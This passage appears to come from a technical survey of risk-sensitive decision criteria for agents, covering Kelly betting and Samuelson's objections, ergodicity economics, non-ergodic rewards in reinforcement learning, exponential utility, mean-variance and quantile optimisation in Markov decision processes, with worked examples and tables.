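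The same calculation works for the coin. If the agent stakes a fraction f, heads multiplies its wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. The growth rate is half the logarithm of (1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f², which is highest at f = 0.25.

| Fraction staked | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.46 | 1.86 | 69% |
| 50% | 11.8 | 1 | 46% |
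| 100% | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |

G is the expected logarithm of the factor by which one bet multiplies the gambler's money, so Kelly's gambler behaves like someone with logarithmic utility. Kelly used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. He insisted that this reason has nothing to do with the value the gambler puts on money. Kelly noted that if the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximise the ordinary mean.

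### What holds in the long run, and what holds for the median

Kelly compared only gamblers who stake fixed fractions. In 1961 Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* allowed a rival gambler to choose each stake based on everything that had happened so far. Let S*ₙ be the wealth after n rounds of an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth in each round, and let Sₙ be the rival's wealth. With probability one, the ratio Sₙ/S*ₙ converges to a finite limit, and the mean of that limit is at most 1. In each round, the rival's choice may give a lower expected logarithm than the best choice would. If these shortfalls sum to infinity, then S*ₙ/Sₙ grows without bound with probability one.

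Breiman also showed that, under a mild technical condition, no strategy reaches a target amount in a shorter expected time than Kelly's rule as the target grows. For even-money bets on a biased coin, he found the strategy most likely to reach a given amount in n tosses. Kelly's rule has a slightly lower chance of doing so, but the difference shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the target.

If the agent stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth over many rounds, maximising the mean of log wealth comes close to maximising median wealth. Log wealth is then a sum of many independent terms, so its distribution is nearly symmetric and its median is close to its mean. Because the logarithm is increasing, the fraction with the highest median log wealth also has the highest median wealth. With the fair coin and an even number of rounds n, the median is exactly (1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²)ⁿᐟ², and 25% is the best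 fixed fraction for it.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, lists maximising the median among the good properties of Kelly's rule. Over a short horizon, though, an agent can reach a higher median by varying its stake. Over two rounds, Kelly's rule stakes 25% of wealth each time and gives a median of 1.0125 times starting wealth. Suppose the agent instead stakes 5/11 of its wealth first, then stops if it wins and stakes everything if it loses. It ends with 1.227 times its starting wealth in three cases out of four, so that is its median, and with 0.49 times in the fourth. The worst outcome under Kelly's rule is 0.81 times starting wealth.

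Over enough rounds, Kelly's rule also gives nearly the best growth at any other fixed quantile, but the number needed can be large. With 100 rounds, the run at the 0.1 quantile has 44 heads, and the best fixed fraction to bet at that quantile is zero. With 10,000 rounds, the best fraction is 22%.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the theorem but rejected the advice to follow the rule. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted in 2011), he conceded that someone who follows the rule "will, with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". But he argued, as he had in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), that people were wrong to conclude that the rule also comes close to maximising expected utility in a long sequence, whatever the utility function.

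In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson described three investors. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, Dick's is the logarithm, and Harriet's is −1/w, where w is wealth. On the bet above, Dick stakes 25%, Tom 50% and Harriet about 12.5%. These fractions are the same for any number of rounds, because the rounds are independent and expected utility separates into one term per round. The terms are multiplied for Tom and Harriet and added for Dick.

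Suppose Dick persuades Tom to stake 25%. Over 100 rounds, Tom values his own strategy as much as receiving 3.46 times his initial wealth for certain, and Dick's as much as receiving only 2.54 times. Taking the advice is therefore as bad for Tom as throwing away 27% of his money at the start, or more than 95% if they play 1,000 rounds. The loss grows with the number of rounds, even though Dick's chance of ending up richer than Tom approaches certainty. According to Ross (1999), Samuelson's point is that this type of convergence is too weak to show that any other choice is irrational.

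Ziemba grants that Samuelson's objections are theoretically correct, and illustrates one of them with a simulation of 700 bets that each return 1.14 on average for every 1 staked. Over 1,000 runs, investors who started with 1,000 and followed the rule ended with a median of 17,269, but one ended with 18. Those who staked half as much had a median of 8,043 and a worst result of 145. Ziemba defends the rule on the practical grounds that investors with many favourable bets and a long horizon have done well with it or a fraction of it.

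He also cites two theoretical replies. Harry Markowitz argued that a portfolio can reasonably be said to do better in the long run if it is certain to overtake another eventually and then stay ahead forever. He added that the rule is asymptotically optimal for someone whose utility depends on the growth rate achieved rather than final wealth. David Luenberger similarly derived the expected logarithm as the criterion for some investors who care only about the infinite tail of the sequence. Both replies describe people for whom the rule is right, but neither gives Tom a reason to adopt their preferences. Kelly had already conceded in 1956 that if the game stops after N bets, the answer depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune.

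The long run may also be too far off to matter. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that reaching it can take quite a long time with risky investments. With the coin, an agent staking 25% needs about 870 rounds, or more than 70 years at one round a month, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who never bets.

### Time averages and their critics

The physicist Ole Peters gave the argument for growth rates a new foundation. In *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), he wrote that a time average has a clear meaning for a single system, whereas anyone who averages over many copies of the system must justify doing so. He described averaging over copies as assuming infinitely many parallel universes. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he claimed that many puzzles in economics disappear once one asks whether the two averages agree.

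A process is ergodic if its average over infinitely many runs at one moment equals its average over infinitely many moments of one run. The gains from the full-stake bet are not ergodic, because their mean over runs keeps growing while their average along a single run tends to zero. The changes in log wealth are ergodic, since they average ½ log 0.9 both over runs and over time. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, generalise this by looking for the function of wealth whose changes are ergodic. This function is the logarithm when gains are multiplicative and wealth itself when they are additive. In their view, a utility function should reflect the environment instead of the agent's personality.

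The recommended choices are often the same as those of expected utility theory, and the dispute is about how to justify them. Peters acknowledged in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that his solution is mathematically equivalent to Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century use of logarithmic utility.

Ergodicity alone doesn't justify choosing the logarithm, because the percentage gain per round is also ergodic. That gain averages plus 5% over runs and along almost any single long run, even as that run loses nearly everything. The logarithm is the better guide only because its changes add up to the logarithm of final wealth. One still has to decide that the agent should want long-run growth, and Samuelson denied that it should.

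Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, criticised Peters from the side of decision theory. A post recorded by Altmetric, apparently by one of the three, summarises their complaint that the approach is faithful to only a narrow subset of preferences. Tom and Harriet show why this is serious. They face the same coin as Dick, so if the environment determines the utility function, both are making a mistake, even if they will play only once. The statistician Andrew Gelman also took the economists' side in *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020). He called it silly to suggest that economists don't study how people actually make decisions, though he blamed economists for teaching an oversimplified form of utility theory.

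Some evidence suggests that people adjust their choices to the environment. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, found that their subjects' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gains were multiplicative and roughly linear utility when they were additive. This is evidence against each person having one fixed utility function for money, but it doesn't show whether someone who responds differently is wrong.

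### Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic rewards

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, turned the coin bet into a learning task. The agent starts with 100 and chooses what fraction to stake each round. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for 100,000 episodes, then ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. They repeated this with two other training signals.

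| Reward in each round | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a learned function of wealth | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The first agent did badly even by the mean, which it was supposed to maximise. When Baumann and colleagues ran its policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,010, because the larger sample included more of the rare runs that the mean depends on. They point out that this is higher than the mean of the agent trained on log wealth, but that mean came from only 100 runs, so the two aren't directly comparable. The medians are more informative. A constant stake of 25% would have a median of about 49,800, so neither of the successful agents found the best policy.

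The learned function is useful when nobody knows how the rewards arise. Let v(u) be the variance of the next change when the return so far is u. The transformation is

h(x) = ∫ 1/√v(u) du, taken from 0 to x,

which stretches the scale where changes are small and compresses it where they are large, so that the transformed changes all have about the same variance. In the coin bet, the size of a change is proportional to wealth. Then v(u) is proportional to u², and h is the logarithm up to constants (strictly, the integral has to start above 0). To estimate h, the algorithm takes the returns along a run, fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the squared changes, and integrates. For the coin, a single run with everything staked was enough.

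They also tried the method on two standard control tasks, using a version of REINFORCE, an algorithm that updates the policy only after a complete run. In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They doubled the length of the pole between training and testing, and the transformation helped slightly. In reacher, a jointed arm has to follow a target. They made one link 50% longer for testing, and only the agent with the transformation still succeeded. These results come from five training runs per method. They show robustness to a changed machine rather than growth over a long run, so they provide little evidence about whether non-ergodicity caused the standard agent's failure.

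Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, do not use the transformation. Their agent maximises (1 − λ) times the expected return plus λ times the growth rate, which it estimates from a geometric mean over a sliding window of recent rewards. According to the survey by Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, the agent learns a winning strategy for the coin at λ = 1, and outperforms standard multi-step Q-learning on cart-pole and a simulated lunar landing. It works only with a discrete set of actions, and the designer has to tune both λ and the window length.

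The survey also describes a 2025 method by Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis that leaves the reward unchanged. The agent repeatedly chooses between the same safe and risky multipliers within each training episode, and it learns to switch to the safe one near the point that the growth rate predicts. This is probably because training never samples the rare runs that pull the mean away from the typical result, so the average over the sampled runs is close to a typical run. If so, the method depends on a finite sample, and with short episodes and enough training the agent should drift back towards maximising the mean.

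Agents that maximise average reward per step over an infinite horizon still have this problem, as Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain, because they take the expectation over runs before letting time go to infinity. In the coin example, such an agent would stake everything.

The survey gives conditions under which the problem doesn't arise. If there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the transition, and a fixed policy always leads the agent into the same group of states, which it then keeps revisiting without a fixed cycle, the average reward along almost every long run equals the long-run mean, wherever the agent starts. These conditions cover an example that the 2023 paper had presented as non-ergodic, in which an agent moves at random between a state worth +1 and a state worth −1. The variance of the total reward grows without limit, but the total divided by the number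 of steps tends to zero, so the rewards are ergodic. In such environments the mean and the median of the average reward converge, and the choice between them matters less the longer the run.

The conditions fail when rewards depend on accumulated wealth, when the environment keeps changing, or when the agent can enter a state it never leaves. As an example of the last case, the survey describes a delivery robot that can take a direct route worth 90 points, with a 1% chance of destruction on each trip, or a safe route worth 80. The direct route has the higher mean per trip, 89 against 80, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually. This example is a weaker argument against the mean than the coin is. A destroyed robot earns nothing on later trips, so the safe route has the higher mean total over 23 or more trips. The mistake is to average over one trip when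 the robot has to make many. With the coin, a longer horizon only increases the full stake's advantage in the mean.

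## Exponential utility, variance and the failure of step-by-step planning, from 1972

An agent with ten states, two actions and twenty steps has 2²⁰⁰ deterministic policies to choose from, even if its choices depend only on the present state and the time. If it maximises the mean, it can work backwards from the last step, picking one action for each state and step. This takes only 200 decisions, instead of a comparison of every policy. Richard Bellman introduced this method, dynamic programming, in 1954. The method relies on a property of the mean that the median and the variance lack.

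### The Bellman equation

Let Gₜ be the total reward from step t to the end of the run. It is the next reward plus the total after that, so Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + Gₜ₊₁. If the agent takes action a in state s and then follows some fixed policy, the mean is

E[Gₜ | s, a] = E[rₜ₊₁ | s, a] + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · E[Gₜ₊₁ | s′],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This sum is the step that does the work. It averages the means of the continuations, each weighted by its probability, and the result is the mean of everything that may follow. Probability theorists call this the tower property. Because the weights are never negative, improving the mean from any next state can never lower the mean from s. The agent can therefore settle what to do in each later state first, without knowing how it will get there. With Vₜ(s) for the highest mean obtainable from s, this gives the Bellman equation:

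Vₜ(s) = max over a of { E[rₜ₊₁ | s, a] + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) }.

The value after the last step is 0. *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem* (Kováčová and Rudloff, 2020) describes the benefit of step-by-step planning as replacing one complicated problem with a series of easier one-step problems.

The median has no tower property. Suppose the first step leads to state A, B or C with equal probability. From A or B, the run returns 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. From C, it always returns 0. The conditional medians are 10, 10 and 0, and their median is 10. But the whole run returns 10 with probability only 0.4, so its median is 0. The conditional means are 6, 6 and 0, and their average, 4, is the overall mean.

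### A plan that the agent later abandons

The example of the order that might fall through, which showed how the median violates independence, becomes a planning problem if the agent chooses after learning whether the order stands. At the start, an agent that maximises the median plans to take the sure 5 if the order stands. When it learns that the order does stand, it switches to the risky option, whose median is now 10, even though it made its plan for this case.

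An agent that always switches in effect follows the risky policy, whose median from the start is 0 instead of 5, so it does worse by its own original standard. An agent that plans backwards makes the same mistake. It selects the risky option at the later step and assigns that step a value of 10. It then takes the median of 10, with probability 0.6, and 0, with probability 0.4, so it assigns a value of 10 to a policy whose median is 0.

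A plan is time-consistent if, at every later step, the policy that was best at the start is still best for the rest of the run. *Time-Consistency in the Mean-Variance Problem* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) uses this definition.

An agent that maximises an expected utility avoids the reversal because, under independence, the branch with the cancellation cannot affect the choice in the other branch. It may still need memory. For example, an agent that maximises the mean of √G has to know how much reward it has already collected. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* handles such utilities by extending the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. The extended state usually includes the reward so far, which can make the number of states very large.

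### Exponential utility

One family of utilities needs no such record. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, considered an agent with constant risk sensitivity, which maximises

C(G) = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βG)].

C(G) is the certain equivalent of G, the certain return that the agent values as much as the random one. A positive β makes the agent averse to risk and a negative β makes it seek risk. As β approaches 0, C(G) approaches the mean. C(G) is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance when β is small, and exactly equal to it when G is normally distributed.

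At β = 0.1, the certain equivalent is 4.78 for the long shot (30 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0) and −27.2 for the hidden loss (11 with probability 0.9, otherwise −50), so the agent prefers the safe 10 to both. It switches to the long shot when β falls below about 0.0195. The variance approximation gives a threshold of 0.0185.

The exponential turns sums into products, so exp(−β(r + G′)) = exp(−βr) · exp(−βG′). Let Wₜ(s) be the lowest mean of exp(−βGₜ) that the agent can obtain from s, for positive β. Then

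Wₜ(s) = min over a of E[exp(−βrₜ₊₁) · Wₜ₊₁(s′)],

starting from W = 1 after the last step. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* derive the same recursion for costs. They point out that it resembles the ordinary one if each transition probability is multiplied by the exponential factor, although these weights no longer sum to 1. Howard and Matheson used value iteration (repeated backward updates) for runs of finite length. For endless runs they developed a policy iteration procedure, which improves one fixed policy at a time.

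The recursion works because rewards already collected only multiply the expected utility of every option by the same positive factor. A past reward of 100 adds 100 to the certain equivalent of every option and leaves their order unchanged. The agent also satisfies independence, since it maximises an expected utility. At β = 0.1, it prefers the risky option to the sure 5 both once the order stands, with certain equivalents of 5.84 and 5, and beforehand, with 3.09 and 2.69. Among expected utilities, only the linear and exponential ones allow this plain form of dynamic programming.

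The certain equivalent can also be written as the result of a game against an opponent who distorts the probabilities:

C(G) = min over Q of { E_Q[G] + (1/β) · D(Q‖P) }.

Here P is the true distribution, Q is the opponent's choice, and the relative entropy D(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from P. For the long shot at β = 0.1, the opponent cuts the probability of winning from 0.4 to 0.032. The mean falls to 0.96, and adding the opponent's penalty of 3.82 for the distortion gives the certain equivalent of 4.78. *Risk Sensitive MDPs* relates the recursion for average cost over an endless run to a game of this type. A designer who doubts the model of the environment may find this interpretation a better reason to use exponential utility than any attitude to risk.

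Constant risk sensitivity is a strong assumption because it requires an agent to treat a given gamble the same way whether it has a fortune or nothing. This rules out Kelly's gambler, who stakes a fraction of his wealth. β also depends on the unit of reward, so changing from euros to cents without dividing β by 100 makes the agent far more cautious.

Discounting causes another difficulty, because it shrinks a reward t steps ahead by a factor of γᵗ, so the agent judges a gamble at that step with the coefficient βγᵗ. Suppose it can choose between the safe policy and the long shot at every step, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It picks the safe policy for the first sixteen steps and the long shot from then on, though nothing in the environment has changed. This fits the finding of *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* that, under exponential utility, optimal policies for an infinite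 horizon need not be stationary. An agent that restarted its discounting at each step would keep postponing the long shot and never carry out its plan.

### The variance can be evaluated but not optimised step by step

Exponential utility penalises variance only approximately, so one might prefer to penalise variance directly, as Harry Markowitz did for investment portfolios in 1952. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, argue that people seem to have a good understanding of how to use variance, whereas the coefficient of an exponential utility is unintuitive.

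Sobel derived a recursion for the variance of the discounted return in 1982, and Tamar and colleagues derived a similar one for runs that end. Fix a policy, and let M(s) and D(s) be the mean and variance of the total reward from state s. If the reward depends only on the current state, then

D(s) = Σ p(s′ | s) · D(s′) + [ Σ p(s′ | s) · M(s′)² − (Σ p(s′ | s) · M(s′))² ].

The first sum is the average of the variances that remain after the next step. The bracket is the variance of the means of the next states. With discounting, the right-hand side is multiplied by γ². Once the means are known, the equations are linear in the variances, so evaluating a given policy is easy.

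Finding the best policy this way fails because the bracket depends on how the means of the different next states compare, so making one continuation worse can reduce the overall variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) give a small example in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. The agent maximises the mean minus 7 times the variance. It can stop with 0, or gamble on a first reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it gambles, it then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1.

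| Plan | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble, then always take 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gamble, then take 1 only after a first reward of 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best plan is to even out the total by refusing the second reward after a lucky start. But once the agent has received the first reward, no uncertainty remains, and refusing the second only lowers its total by 1, so the plan is not time-consistent. It is also hard to defend at the start, because always taking the second reward gives at least as much in every run and more in half of them. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small.

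The agent also has to remember its first reward to even out the total. If the variance must be zero and the policy can depend only on the state and the time, the agent's best option is to stop.

Randomising can help too. Suppose one action has mean and variance 0, another has mean and variance 1, and the variance must be at most 0.5. An agent that always makes the same choice must take the first action. If it takes the second with probability 0.29, it meets the limit and has a mean of 0.29. If the agent only maximises the mean, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

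### How hard the problem is

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that maximising the mean under a limit on the variance is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm for it would also solve a very large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm. Their proof uses the puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The run ends at once with a total of 0 with probability one half. Otherwise, the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to add or subtract it. The variance is zero only if these longer runs also total 0. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8, the agent can add 3 and 5 and subtract 8. A policy with zero variance exists exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

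This proof needs large numbers to make the problem hard. If the rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, the total after T steps has at most 2KT + 1 possible values, so the agent can add the total to the state. With 10 states, 20 steps and rewards of up to 100, there are at most 40,010 combinations of state and total. The mean of the total and the mean of its square are linear in the probabilities of reaching each combination and taking each action there. Linear programming can therefore determine whether some policy has a given mean and a variance below a given limit. Mannor and Tsitsiklis offer an approximation for the best trade-off over all means.

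If the policy cannot depend on the reward so far, the problem is computationally hard even when the numbers in it are small. This affects learning systems, whose policies often depend only on the current observation. Without the reward so far, the best achievable score is worse and also harder to find.

Algorithms came slowly. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that Sobel's early study contained no optimisation algorithm. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) says there is still no efficient approach for total reward over a finite horizon. That is fair for the general problem, but the linear programs of 2011 handle small cases with coarse rewards.

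### Commitment, equilibrium and nested objectives

An agent whose objective is not time-consistent can commit to its initial plan. In the example where the score is the mean minus 7 times the variance, it gambles, uses the second reward to even out the total, and scores 1. Alternatively, it can predict what it will want later and choose its first move accordingly. In the example, it predicts that it will take the second reward whatever the result of the gamble, so it stops and scores 0. An agent that neither commits nor predicts its change of mind gambles and scores −0.25.

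Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare these two responses for an investor who divides wealth between a riskless asset and risky ones, and wants a small value of the variance of final wealth minus a multiple of its mean. The calculation for a committed investor uses the identity

Var(X) = min over b of E[(X − b)²].

For a fixed target b, the problem is to minimise a mean, which dynamic programming can do. The investor solves it for every b and picks the best. With one risky asset and no interest, the amount invested is proportional to b − x, where x is current wealth. The investor therefore takes larger risks after losses and smaller ones after gains. Above the target, the amount is negative, so the investor seeks losses, as in the small example, by betting against an asset that gains on average.

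The target depends on the wealth at the start, so the investor would change the plan if allowed to begin again. In the equilibrium, each decision is best given the decisions the investor will make later. The amount invested then depends on the time but not on current wealth, so the investor does not chase losses or try to lose.

Commitment does better than the equilibrium by the original objective, and the difference grows with the horizon. Suppose an investor minimises the variance minus twice the mean, and can buy an asset whose mean return above the riskless rate is one fifth of its standard deviation. By the formulas of Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, commitment improves on holding only the riskless asset by 1.04ᴺ − 1 after N periods, and the equilibrium does so by 0.04N. Both improvements are 0.04 for one period, but commitment gives 0.48 against 0.40 over 10 periods, and 6.11 against 2 over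 50.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also show that the committed plan becomes time-consistent if the state is the probability distribution of wealth instead of the investor's actual wealth. This distribution evolves without randomness, so a Bellman equation holds for it. When the initial wealth is known, the resulting policy is the same as under commitment. The method is useful for computing the plan, but it gives an investor no new reason to keep to it. The distribution includes levels of wealth the investor might have had, which don't matter to someone who cares only about what can still happen from their actual wealth today.

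A third response is to change the objective to a nested one, which applies the statistic at each step to the value of the next step and so satisfies a Bellman equation by construction. Kováčová and Rudloff call a risk measure time-consistent if two prospects that will be equally risky tomorrow, whatever happens, are equally risky today. For the measures they study, time consistency is equivalent to the nested form.

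The nested median is the median of conditional medians. In the order example, the risky option's nested median is 10 both before and after the agent learns that the order stands. The agent never changes its mind, but more than half of its runs return 0.

Nesting can also make an agent much more cautious than its designer intended. Suppose each step gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the statistic is CVaR at α = 0.5, the average of the worse half of cases. The CVaR of one step is 0. Over two steps, the total is 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its CVaR is 5. The nested value is 0, because it averages only the worse half of cases at each step. Over 100 steps, the CVaR of the total is about 460, and the nested value is still 0. But if the agent learned the results of all 100 steps at once, the nested value would also be about 460.

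A nested objective generally depends on when information arrives as well as on the return distribution, so it is no longer a statistic of that distribution. Exponential utility is an exception because its nested and ordinary forms agree. For other objectives, the nested form provides consistency, but the number that the agent maximises no longer has a simple interpretation.

Kováčová and Rudloff treat mean and risk as separate objectives. At each step, they keep the whole frontier of efficient portfolios, meaning those whose mean can't be raised without adding risk and whose risk can't be reduced without lowering the mean. These frontiers can be computed backwards in time, which they did for a market with two assets over 2,500 periods, or ten years of daily trading. The investor picks a point on the first frontier and then follows a strategy that stays efficient. But the implied trade-off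 between mean and risk changes along the way, so the method does not work for an investor who insists on a fixed trade-off. It also requires a time-consistent risk measure, which rules out variance.

Commitment is often easier for a machine than for a person. If the designer chooses a policy before the run and the machine only executes it, the machine will not switch to a different policy partway through. The problem returns if the machine replans during the run using the same objective.

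### Learning to reduce variance

Training by policy gradient produces a commitment of this kind. The method adjusts the parameters of a policy in small steps that raise the objective as judged from the start of a run. It doesn't need a Bellman equation, but it may stop at a local optimum. Tamar and colleagues applied it to the variance using the formulas

∇E[G] = E[G · ∇log P(τ)]

∇Var(G) = E[G² · ∇log P(τ)] − 2 · E[G] · ∇E[G],

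where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and P(τ) is the probability of the run. The environment's transition probabilities drop out of ∇log P(τ), because they don't depend on those parameters. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient of the mean from sampled runs without a model of the environment.

The product E[G] · ∇E[G] is harder to estimate. If both factors are estimated from the same run, their product has mean E[G² · ∇log P(τ)] instead of E[G] · ∇E[G]. Tamar and colleagues therefore keep running estimates of the mean and variance and update them faster than the policy, so that the estimates nearly settle before the policy changes much. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the algorithm converges to a local optimum of the mean minus a penalty for exceeding the variance limit.

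They tested it on a simplified investment problem with two assets. One paid a fixed rate and could be sold at any time. The other paid a varying rate, had to be held for several periods and might default. Maximising the mean led to a risky policy with higher gains, and limiting the variance to 20 led to a more careful one. They also maximised the Sharpe ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation, and the resulting policy almost never bought the risky asset. They found this surprising enough to recommend further research, but a policy with almost no variance can have the highest ratio even when its mean is modest, because the denominator is so small.

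Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, compared the variance with eight alternatives. In each case the agent maximises E[G] − λD[G], where D is the measure of spread. They object to the variance because its gradient contains the squared return, which makes updates unstable when returns are large. Scaling the rewards down to avoid this changes the problem, because multiplying every reward by c multiplies the mean by c but the variance by c².

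The table defines the nine measures and applies them to the long shot and the hidden loss. CVaR deviation uses α = 0.1, and the inter-quantile range uses levels 0.8 and 0.2.

| Measure | Definition | Long shot | Hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Mean squared distance from the mean | 216 | 334.9 |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the variance | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| Semi-variance | Variance with only returns below the mean counted | 86.4 | 301.4 |
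| Semi-standard deviation | Square root of the semi-variance | 9.3 | 17.4 |
| CVaR deviation | Mean minus CVaR | 12 | 54.9 |
| Gini deviation | Half the mean distance between two independent runs | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Mean deviation | Mean distance from the mean | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| Mean-median deviation | Mean distance from the median | 12 | 6.1 |
| Inter-quantile range | Upper quantile minus lower quantile | 30 | 0 |

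Penalising the variance can encourage an agent to take deliberate losses, but penalising some of these other measures does not. The mean minus λ times the CVaR deviation equals (1 − λ) times the mean plus λ times CVaR. If λ is at most 1, both weights are non-negative, so the agent never gains by making a run worse. The same is true when λ times the Gini deviation is subtracted, because the quantile at level q then has a weight of 1 − λ(2q − 1), which is never negative for λ up to 1.

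Luo and colleagues ran four kinds of task:

- In a maze, each move costs 1. The shortest route crosses a cell whose reward is random with a mean of −1, and a slightly longer route avoids it. They tried four distributions for the random reward: normal, uniform, Pareto (with one long tail) and one constructed to contain outliers.
- In LunarLander, the agent has to land a spacecraft without crashing. Landing on the right half of the ground adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 100.
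- In InvertedPendulum, the agent balances a pole, and positions to the right of a boundary add noise with a standard deviation of 10.
- In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot runs, and positions behind a boundary add noise with a standard deviation of 50.

The variance and the semi-variance did badly throughout. In the maze, their gradient estimates fluctuated far more than those of the other measures, and in the two robotics tasks, agents trained with them failed to learn a reasonable policy. Agents trained with each of the seven other measures found the cautious route in the maze, although the standard deviation did well only when the noise was normal or close to normal.

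In LunarLander, agents trained with the CVaR, Gini, mean and semi-standard deviations landed on the quiet side more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for those trained with the standard deviation or the mean-median deviation. Luo and colleagues attribute part of the mean-median deviation's weakness to its estimator. A run whose return equals the sample median counts in both halves of the gradient formula, and its two contributions can cancel. This happens often when many runs have the same return.

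In HalfCheetah, all the measures except the variance and semi-variance, seven in total, led to higher returns than ordinary PPO, which has no penalty for spread. Avoiding noise may therefore help an agent learn even if its designer cares only about the mean. The inter-quantile range produced the most cautious behaviour in HalfCheetah, but it was very sensitive to λ in the maze. Luo and colleagues recommend the CVaR and Gini deviations as the most reliable. They don't prove that the methods converge, and they report that similar noise in some other robotics tasks made both cautious and ordinary agents fail.

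The results are better evidence about the quality of the gradient estimates than about which measure best captures risk. Three of the four tasks used only normal noise, and for normally distributed returns all nine measures increase with the standard deviation, so they rank policies by risk in the same order. Their rankings differ for the hidden loss, which has a larger variance and CVaR deviation than the long shot but a smaller Gini deviation. If a constant were added to one policy's returns to make the two means equal, an agent with a Gini penalty would choose the policy with the one in ten chance of disaster.

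## Computing and learning policies for the median and other quantiles, from 1995

Planning one step at a time fails for the median, but it works for the probability of reaching a fixed target, because that probability is an expected utility. Maximising that probability gives an indirect way to optimise a quantile.

In 1995 Filar, Krass and Ross studied percentile criteria for processes that run forever. Their algorithm optimises a quantile of the long-run average reward, as Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017) report in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*. Endless runs are easier to handle than finite ones in one respect. With finitely many states, the average reward settles at the mean for whichever group of recurring states the run ends up in, so the only lasting uncertainty is which group that will be. If the target is an average of 6, the agent maximises its chance of ending up in a group that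 meets the target, such as one that averages 7.

Over a finite number of steps, luck in the individual rewards doesn't average out, so the agent needs to keep a record of it.

### Searching over targets

Gilbert and colleagues find the best quantile by solving a series of problems, each of which maximises P(G > w) for a different target w. The quantile of G at level q is above w exactly when P(G > w) is above 1 − q, so some policy has a quantile above w exactly when the maximum of P(G > w) over all policies is above 1 − q. The best quantile is the smallest w for which this maximum is at most 1 − q.

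In the earlier example, the order has a 0.4 chance of falling through, in which case the return is 0. If it goes through, the agent chooses between a certain return of 5 and a risky option that returns 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

| Return to exceed | Chance with the sure 5 | Chance with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.42 |

For the median, the chance has to be above 0.5. The sure 5 passes the test at 0 and neither option passes it at 5, so the best median is 5. The agent must take its policy from the test at 0, because the policy that does best in the test at 5 is the risky one, whose median is 0. Gilbert and colleagues point out this problem in general terms. To secure a quantile of 5, the agent has to maximise its chance of getting at least 5, which here is the same as getting more than 0.

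The algorithm starts with the range between the lowest and highest possible returns, tests the target in the middle, and keeps the half that contains the answer. It repeats this until the range is within the chosen tolerance. With a range of 1,000 and a tolerance of 1, ten tests are enough.

Each test is an expected utility problem, which the agent can solve backwards if it knows its reward so far. Let Vₜ(s, w) be the best chance of exceeding the target from state s at step t with a reward of w already collected. After the last step, V is 1 if w exceeds the target and 0 otherwise. Before that,

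Vₜ(s, w) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′, w + r(s, a)).

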